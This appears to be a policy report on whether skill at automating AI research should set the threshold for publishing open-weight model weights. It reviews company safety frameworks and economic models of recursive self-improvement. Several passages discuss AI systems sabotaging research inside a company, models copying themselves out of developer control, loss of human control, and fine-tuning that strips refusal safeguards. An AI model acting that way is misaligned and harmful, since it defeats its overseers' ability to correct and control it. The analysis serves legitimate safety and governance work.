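# AI research automation as a threshold for releasing open-weight models

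## Open weights, AI research and the claim in outline

A large AI model is, for the most part, a file of weights: billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. With a comparatively short program to run them, the weights are the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests through an interface, an API. Others publish it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training process. (Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself.)

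A developer who publishes weights may still want a release threshold, a level of capability above which it would keep them private. The usual candidates for this threshold are help with biological weapons or with cyberattacks. The claim here is that the ability to speed up machine-learning research should set the threshold instead. On this view, an open-weight model that does AI research well gives everyone who downloads it the means to build something stronger, and the original developer has no control over what they build.

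### What publishing the weights allows

A company that serves a model through an API can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and quickly replace the model. It can do none of this once someone has downloaded a copy. Users can run as many copies as their hardware allows, on a private cluster or on rented machines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developer does not see this use by default, although companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they run and could help with monitoring. Users can also fine-tune the model, that is, continue training it on new examples, usually for a small fraction of the original cost.

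Fine-tuning can remove refusals as well as add skills. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and often place separate filters around the models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes switching off these outside filters as trivial. Removing refusals trained into the weights takes more work, but people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to do so. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal harder. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest models already takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect the misuse risk at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

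An open-weight release is also permanent. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show this. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Taking down the official page makes a model harder to get, but existing copies keep working and users can share them with each other. The developer also can't ensure that every copy receives a safety update, as the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted. This permanence matters for the timing of a decision, because a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later.

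*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists, among the risks of open weights, later improvements that raise a model's capabilities well beyond what tests showed before release. These improvements may come from better fine-tuning or from better software for letting the model act on its own. The developer therefore bases an irreversible decision on test results that can go out of date.

There is a serious case for publishing weights, and part of it concerns research. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, which an API does not provide. Tse and colleagues also list as benefits wider scrutiny, use by organisations that cannot send their data elsewhere, a less concentrated industry, and the ability of researchers with few resources to build on existing systems. That last benefit makes it hard to draw a clear line, because the same mechanism is a danger according to the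 claim.

### What goes into a stronger model

Building a stronger model takes labour, computing power, data and methods. Labour is the work of researchers and engineers, who think up changes, write the code and interpret the results. Some of the computing power, called experiment compute, goes into testing ideas, often on small models. The rest, called training compute, goes into the long run that produces the finished model. Data includes text and, increasingly, practice tasks on which a model's attempts are scored. Methods are the designs and training recipes. When they improve, a developer can reach the same capability with less computing power, which is called algorithmic progress.

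A released model most directly supplies labour. Each running copy can do some of the work that would otherwise take a trained person's time. The argument that this matters a great deal depends on such people being scarce. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, puts the number of researchers at the frontier in the thousands and suggests that AI systems might add the equivalent of millions, because many copies can run in parallel.

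Running copies takes chips, though, and releasing a model's weights doesn't supply them. An actor who wants a thousand AI researchers has to pay to run them, to carry out the experiments they design, and to do the final training run. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 series, which took 3.3 million processor hours, would have cost around $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost for leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

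Open weights provide only part of the other inputs. The weights embody training compute that someone else has already paid for, so a downloader can start from the released model and improve it. This route has become more important because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A capable model can also produce data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a July 2025 workshop, includes an account from an employee of a leading AI company. He described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. A developer can publish weights without the code that made them, and a downloader then has to work out the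 training methods again, with or without the model's help.

### From coding help to recursive self-improvement

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work in developing AI that human researchers and engineers would otherwise do. Most of the literature calls it "AI R&D automation". Toner and colleagues arrange this work in four levels. From lowest to highest, they are software and hardware engineering; conducting experiments; ideation, which means proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them; and strategy and leadership, which includes choosing directions and setting priorities. The lower two roughly match the job of a research engineer, and the upper two that of a research scientist.

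Automation of AI research tends to progress through four stages. The first is coding help, where a person decides what to build and the model writes or repairs the code. In the second, delegated experiments, the person hands over a whole question, such as whether a change to the training recipe helps, and an AI agent writes the code, runs the test and reports back. The third is a research loop, where agents propose experiments, run them, judge the results and build on them over many rounds, while a person checks in occasionally. The last is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop their successors with little or no human work. The stages overlap, and one company can be at different stages in different projects.

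In late 2026 leading companies have automated part of their AI research. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. GovAI cites a report from Anthropic that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Some participants in the 2025 workshop expected rapid progress towards full automation, while others expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle this disagreement in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence.

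Those figures describe closed models inside the companies that make them. Open-weight models are some months behind. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Barry found a similar gap for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Cyber skill is an imperfect stand-in for research skill, and the lag in research skill could be longer or shorter.

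### Uplift, acceleration and misuse thresholds

Two numbers that both seem to measure how much AI speeds things up are easily confused. One of them, research uplift, is the factor by which AI assistance raises a researcher's useful output. Toner and colleagues cite Anthropic, whose security engineers reported that problems that used to take 10 to 15 minutes of manual scanning now resolve three times as quickly. That is an uplift of three on one kind of task, and we can infer little from it about the engineers' output over a month.

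Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier reference period. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This figure can be lower or higher than the speedup in researchers' own work. Researchers who write code three times faster may spend the time they save waiting for experiments to finish, and a company's progress can accelerate because it bought more chips.

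A domain-specific misuse threshold limits a model's release based on one kind of harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the standard example, arguing that the weights of a model with expert-level skill in virology should stay private because publishing them could let people without that expertise engineer catastrophic biological weapons. Applying this kind of threshold requires assessing what someone could do with the model itself. Applying a threshold at AI research automation also requires assessing what model someone could build with it, and what that next model could do.

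Either kind of threshold needs a baseline, and the usual one is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what already available models and tools allow. Kapoor and colleagues' procedure for assessing the marginal risk of deliberate misuse is to name the threat and the likely attacker, establish how much risk exists without open models and which defences are already in place, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily new defences could respond, and state the assumptions. They checked seven published misuse analyses against these steps and found six incomplete. They also tried the procedure on two cases themselves. For automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk of the open models of early 2024 to be low, since attackers and defenders both had such tools already. For fabricated sexual images of real people, they judged it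 considerable, because fine-tuned open models had made the images far easier to produce and defending against them seemed hard. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to evaluate openness.

The idea applies to AI research, but imperfectly. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of yet. A model built with the help of a released one is close to being such a risk, because it does not exist at the time of the release, so nobody can test it. The comparison therefore has to be between what actors could build with the new release and what they could build with the models they already have.

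### The claim in five premises

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) comes close to making this claim. It warns that automated AI development makes dangerous capabilities more likely to spread, because a model that was stolen, or that copied itself out of its developer's control, could improve itself or other systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model without having to steal it. Applied to open release, the argument has five premises.

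1. The released model substitutes for scarce research labour. It does work for which an actor would otherwise have to hire trained researchers and engineers. The evidence is in "Testing a model's research ability before release" and "Randomized trials of AI help for expert programmers and researchers".
2. Labour is what most actors lack. They have, or can rent, enough of the other inputs for extra researchers to make a difference. This is the question of "Which actors could build a stronger model".
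3. The added research yields stronger models, and does not run out in small gains or in waiting for experiments. "How research labour and computing power combine to produce better models" covers the theory, and "Measuring acceleration inside AI companies" the record so far.
4. The stronger models include dangerous ones that their makers built without safeguards. With many independent developers, it may take only one. See "Many actors running research loops".
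5. Release is the step that nobody can reverse, so the limit belongs there and not at some later point in the chain. The irreversibility itself is as described above; what a developer should do about it is the matter of "Turning the threshold into a release rule".

Even if all five hold, they establish only that research ability is a reason to withhold weights. The stronger claim, that this ability sets the limit ahead of biology and cyber, depends on which dangerous ability open-weight models reach first and on how the harms compare. Those questions are covered in "Whether biological uplift or AI research automation comes first" and "Whether the research threshold outweighs misuse thresholds". The claim also depends on where "substantially speeds up research" begins, a line that several AI companies have already tried to draw for their own models.

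## How AI companies define the threshold

Several AI companies have published frameworks in which they list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and describe the safeguards they will apply once a model reaches it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each include a threshold for AI research. Meta did not include one in the Frontier AI Framework it published in February 2025, although it was then publishing the weights of its Llama models. Its thresholds covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

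Google addresses open release directly. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the consequences for open release can only be inferred from the safeguards each threshold triggers and the reasons each company gives.

### Google

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, made a claim very close to the one examined here. It warned that misusing models that speed up AI progress could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". At the lower of two levels, a model could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or could do as much for other research groups. Google was concerned that mishandling such a model could help malicious actors develop their own cutting-edge AI. At the higher level, a model could automate all AI research and development for a fraction of the cost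 of human labour. Google thought that this might let "any actor with adequate computational resources" quickly reach capabilities more dangerous than any others in the framework.

Both statements are conditional. At the higher level, an actor still needs the computing power, so the argument doesn't apply to everyone who can download the model. At the lower level, Google expected more harm from misuse if AI models had by then acquired abilities like those it was tracking in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous action. The harm comes from those other abilities, but research ability matters because a model below the biological threshold could help someone build one above it.

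Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, also has two levels, but defines them differently. A model reaches the acceleration level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates as a result. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The 2024 definition was based on a model's capabilities, but the acceleration level now depends on the effect the model has already had on AI progress. This makes it awkward to use in release decisions, because the company can gather the evidence only by using the model in its own research for a while. A company that publishes weights as soon as training ends would have no such evidence.

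Google's reasons are still about outsiders obtaining the weights. It warns that "unrestricted access" to a model at the acceleration level could significantly help a threat actor move on to more powerful models, and that theft of such a model could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. At the automation level, it says the outcome could be catastrophic without an effective defence against rapidly improving systems controlled by hostile actors.

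Google recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that grades how well a developer protects its weights from theft. It recommends level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. The recommendation is lower, "level 2+", for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. That level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. So Google already appears to treat AI research ability as the most dangerous capability to let out.

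This ranking is only partly useful for decisions about open release, because the security levels reflect who could steal a model as well as how much damage it could do. Google recommends a lower level for biological and similar weapons partly because the people a model would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. Once the weights are published, those people no longer need to steal them. A ranking by damage alone might be different.

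Google also doesn't recommend more than level 3 for acceleration, because it expects the speedup to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows rather than from the model alone, so the weights matter less. If this is right, someone who downloads the weights gets only part of what made the company faster. This is a real objection to the proliferation argument, but Google gives no evidence for it and doesn't repeat it for the automation level. A downloader could also rebuild some of the missing software with the model's help.

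When testing for misuse, Google allows for the possibility that outsiders will work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. It makes no such allowance for AI research, because it doubts that other groups will put significantly more effort into such research than it does. It therefore uses the acceleration of its own research as evidence. This assumption seems reasonable for a closed model and a single rival, but it is weaker for published weights, which thousands of people can go on improving for years.

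Version 3.1 leaves a way to publish a model that has reached either research level. Google sets two conditions for accepting the risk of such a model. Deployment safeguards must reduce the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. The weights must also have the recommended security, unless Google judges that other security is adequate (for example, because it matches what others apply to similar models) or that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The same exception applies to the misuse thresholds. Google gives no method for weighing the benefits against the risks.

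The exception covers only the security condition. An open release is still a deployment outside the company, so the condition on deployment safeguards still applies. Google's examples of these safeguards for AI research are monitoring, auditing, limits on what the model can access, and alignment training (training the model to behave as its developer intends). Most of these work only if the developer is running the model. Alignment training remains in the published weights, but users can remove its effects by fine-tuning. On a strict reading, it would be very hard to publish a model at either research level, whatever the benefits, though the exception suggests that Google doesn't want to rule it out.

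### Anthropic

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help, but none for AI research. The company added one in October 2024. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives two reasons: AI might advance so quickly and unpredictably that the company could not evaluate and address the new risks in time, and the ability to automate AI research might be an early sign of automated research in other fields.

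In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in training compute with algorithmic progress. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and early 2024 compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the initial training contributed a further factor of 3. Together these multiply to about 35 times a year. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of such progress in one year, or 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000 times.

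For AI R&D-5, Anthropic required at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. For AI R&D-4, it required protection against non-state attackers and a written case showing how it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. In May 2025 it added that the threat at AI R&D-4 generally does not depend on stolen weights, and consists of AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company. The AI R&D-4 threshold therefore had little to do with proliferation, even though a published model that could do a junior researcher's job would clearly be useful to other developers.

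Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and described the acceleration threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to either acceleration of progress or research uplift. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant acceleration, measured across AI capabilities in aggregate. A footnote in version 3.1 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example: if compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold improvement in one year.

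Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, sets out two ways for a model to reach the threshold. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A model also reaches it if the company observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December.

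The July revision changed the baseline. Suppose progress is back at its former pace with AI assistance but would have slowed to half that pace without it. AI has then doubled progress relative to what it would otherwise have been, which could count as a doubling under the April wording. It does not count under the July wording, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without significant AI contributions. Anthropic said it wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

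The July threshold is a sensible choice for a company watching for runaway progress in its own research, but it fits a release decision less well. Someone who downloads a model benefits from the whole difference between working with it and without it, even if progress at the company that made it looks flat. A model could stay below the threshold and still supply other developers with a great deal of research labour.

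*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic has since determined that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so its policy bears on open release only by implication. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a convincing argument that no outside user or team, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly RAND level 4. A developer that publishes its weights can't meet the standard by securing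 them, so it would have to show that the model is safe for anyone to use.

However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following it alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A developer deciding whether to publish weights could make the same argument, especially if a rival is about to publish similar weights.

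### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Until April 2025, self-improvement belonged to a wider category called Model Autonomy, which also covered acting for long periods without direction, and surviving and replicating independently. OpenAI separated self-improvement because it saw a distinct risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

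A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is improving models by a whole generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks), and keeping up that pace for several months.

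OpenAI's stated reasons for its thresholds concern its own AI development. It treats the High level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as a deadline for progress on the security and safety research it will need at the Critical level. At Critical, new capabilities and risks could appear faster than OpenAI can identify them through oversight, and people might lose control of the system.

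When a model is rated High in biology, OpenAI's framework requires both security controls and protections against misuse before outsiders can use it. When a model is rated High in self-improvement, the framework specifically requires only security controls, so OpenAI asks for no special safeguard against customers who use the model to develop AI. A duty to protect weights from theft is hard to reconcile with publishing them, so a High rating counts against open release. But OpenAI justifies that duty as preparation for the next level and doesn't discuss what other people might build.

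OpenAI commits to halting further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A forum post titled *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company has never defined those safeguards. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5. The criticism matters more because OpenAI is trying to reach this capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

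A Critical rating does not necessarily prevent release. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating that same month to a model called Astra, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* presents stronger safeguards as the condition for releasing the model. This approach depends on keeping the model on the company's own servers, so it is little help for an open-weight release.

The thresholds may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a separate framework, still in preparation, for the safety evidence a developer should have before continuing a major training run.

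### Applying the companies' reasons to open release

These thresholds are based on three threat models: fast progress inside the developer, theft of the weights, and loss of control over the AI systems. The three apply to very different degrees when a developer releases the weights deliberately.

OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's test of doubled progress are mainly responses to the risk of fast internal progress, which could make a company's tests and safeguards out of date by the time it finishes them. Most people who download a model have far fewer chips and staff than a frontier company, so the same model would speed up their work by a different amount and from a lower starting point. They may also do no safety testing, so slower progress in their hands is less reassuring than it would be at a large company.

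Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all define their thresholds by comparison with their own researchers or with the pace of frontier progress, which makes the thresholds hard to apply to open-weight releases. A model that doubles the rate of progress at a company with vast experiment compute might not do so on a university's cluster. It might also help a small group more, if that group is short of skilled engineers. Google's 2024 wording covered a model that could "comparably accelerate other AI research groups", which is close to what a release threshold needs, but that phrase is missing from the 2026 definitions.

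Theft is the closest comparison to open release, because the thief and the downloader end up with the same file. Google's warning about unrestricted access applies equally to both. Publishing the weights makes them available to everyone, including the hostile actors that security is meant to keep out. A company that thinks it must protect a model from the best-equipped states should therefore need a very good reason to publish it.

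The analogy is imperfect, though, because theft is more dangerous than publication in some ways and less in others. A group able to steal well-guarded weights probably has money, so it is more likely than the average downloader to have the computing power to exploit them. But publication gives the weights to that group too, along with everyone else. A thief inside a company's network may also take training code and data, which open-weight releases usually leave out. And theft gives one actor a secret advantage, while publication also gives the model to academic researchers, competitors and people working on defences. Google's exception for open release makes sense only if the benefits of that wider access can sometimes justify giving the model to hostile actors too.

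Anthropic set its AI R&D-4 threshold because of the risk of losing control of AI, which is also part of the reason for Google's levels and OpenAI's Critical level. A model that does much of a company's research could interfere with how the company trains the next model, or with the evidence about whether that model is safe. Publishing a model's weights puts it in this position only if someone who downloads them lets it run a research loop, which the original developer can't see. Google similarly considers stolen models more likely to be used "without adequate control and oversight".

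The size of this risk depends on whether the model would attempt sabotage. A developer can look for signs of that before release, but the results apply to the published model, not to versions that downloaders fine-tune for research.

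## How research labour and computing power combine to produce better models

Someone who downloads a capable model gains research labour but no extra computing power. Economists have built simple economic models of AI research that show how much progress extra labour produces when computing power stays the same. Most of these describe a leading company whose AI systems take over its research, but the same equations apply to an outsider with much less hardware.

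### From a downloaded file to a better model

The downloader first has to run copies of the model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a developer with enough chips to train a frontier model could then use those chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies. A downloader can run only as many copies as its own chips allow, which might be a few dozen for a large model on a small cluster.

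The copies then propose changes to the training recipe and test them, often by training one small model with the change and another without it. The changes that work add up to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in initial training has fallen by two-thirds each year. A developer can use the saved computing power to train a more capable model. Some improvements also reduce the computing power needed to run each copy, so the same chips can run more AI researchers in the next round.

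Copies of an AI researcher run on the same chips as their experiments, so running more copies leaves less compute for experiments, which need a lot of it. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other training, and only 10% for the final training runs of released models. The balance has since started to shift towards running models. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

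### The production function

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. Most of the work on this question uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (s − 1)/s

R is research output, K is experiment compute and L is labour, whether human or AI. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute relative to labour. When s is 1, the formula becomes R = K^a × L^(1 − a).

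The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by s percent. When s is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When s is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits output no matter how much labour is added. When s is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra compute.

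The following example gives the two inputs equal weight and sets a leading company's compute, labour and output all to 1. If s is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to R = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the output. The table shows the same calculation for other values of s, along with the output of an actor that has as much labour as the leader but only 1% of its experiment compute.

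| Elasticity s | Ten times the labour, same compute | Unlimited labour, same compute | Leader's labour, 1% of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no ceiling | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | no ceiling | 0.30 |

The ceiling falls in proportion to compute. If s is 0.5, an actor with 1% of the leader's experiment compute can never exceed 2% of the leader's starting output, however much labour it adds. The same actor could match that output with 100 times the leader's labour if s is 1, or with about 3.6 times the leader's labour if s is 2.

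### Estimates of the elasticity

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure s from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies an s of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes.

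But the companies' largest models were also growing, so an experiment close in size to the latest model needed more and more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, which replaces raw computing power with the number of such experiments a company can afford. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet compute still took a growing share of spending. This version gives an s of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s were zero, extra labour would be useless without more large experiments.

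The data are too weak to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. The employee counts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. The research compute figures are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu took one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of large experiments by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

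The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across these checks, but this change moves the estimate from above 1 to below 1, where a ceiling exists.

Better records from the same period might not settle the matter. In the table, ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the output when s is 0.83 and 3.2 times when s is 1. Noisy data would make these hard to tell apart, yet output has a ceiling only in the first case. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, so their estimates describe human researchers. A large workforce of AI researchers might organise its experiments quite differently.

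Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and don't offer a replacement. They want AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

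Without good data on AI research, some people have borrowed estimates of s from other industries. A common estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI progress to about six times its current speed however many AI researchers a company added. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that this limit is implausibly low. Factory studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster-thinking. The note's best guess for s, a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, is between 0.83 and 1, which leaves open whether there is any limit.

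### Returns to research and self-sustaining progress

More research output doesn't guarantee steady progress, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs only 50% more papers than the last, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In the model, progress then becomes infinite after eight months, though in practice some physical limit would stop it first.

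The number that separates these two cases is the return to research, r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard equation for this. If A is the level of the technology, then:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is at most 1 and falls when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is larger when ideas more quickly become harder to find. The return to research, r, is λ/β.

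Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, and the number of copies those chips can run rises in proportion to A. Research output then also rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

This result assumes that experiments never become the bottleneck. If experiment compute is fixed, the condition is harder to meet. If s is 1, Whitfill and Wu's conditions imply that r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If s is below 1, research output eventually reaches its ceiling, and progress slows unless ideas become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that ideas become easier to find, because then a fixed number of human researchers could have set off the same explosion without AI.

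Published estimates of r are on both sides of these thresholds. Forethought relies most on image recognition, where the central estimate is 1.4 and the range is 0.8 to 2.4. Tadepalli lists estimates from several fields, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. An automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts the effective return by two-thirds, to below 1. The evidence that progress could be self-reinforcing therefore looks fairly good if experiments are plentiful but much weaker otherwise.

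Tadepalli's own model treats the number of AI researchers separately from what they can do. He points out that in simpler models, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than one of the field's leading scientists. In his version, progress accelerates only if two things grow fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of AI labour each chip supplies on tasks that AI can already do. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) for the second. Both grow fast enough in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against treating this as a probability. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments would make acceleration less likely than in his simulations.

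Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and reach a more cautious result. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and calculate that progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so this is about 9% a point. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but that the gain per point has been rising.

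Progress that is slowing down can still be fast for a while. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. The first doubling is this quick because Forethought assumes a company with enough chips to run an enormous AI workforce.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

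The equations so far treat a better method as equally useful to everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that some of the most important methods are not. An earlier analysis estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and added published estimates for some they couldn't test. At small scale, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

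Much of the gap seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended the trend to the compute used in a large 2023 training run and estimated a gain of several hundred times. A 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against training data also became more valuable at larger scales. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

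A developer with little hardware therefore benefits less from the methods that larger companies discover. It may also be unable to find such methods itself, because an idea that greatly improves a large training run can show little benefit in a small test.

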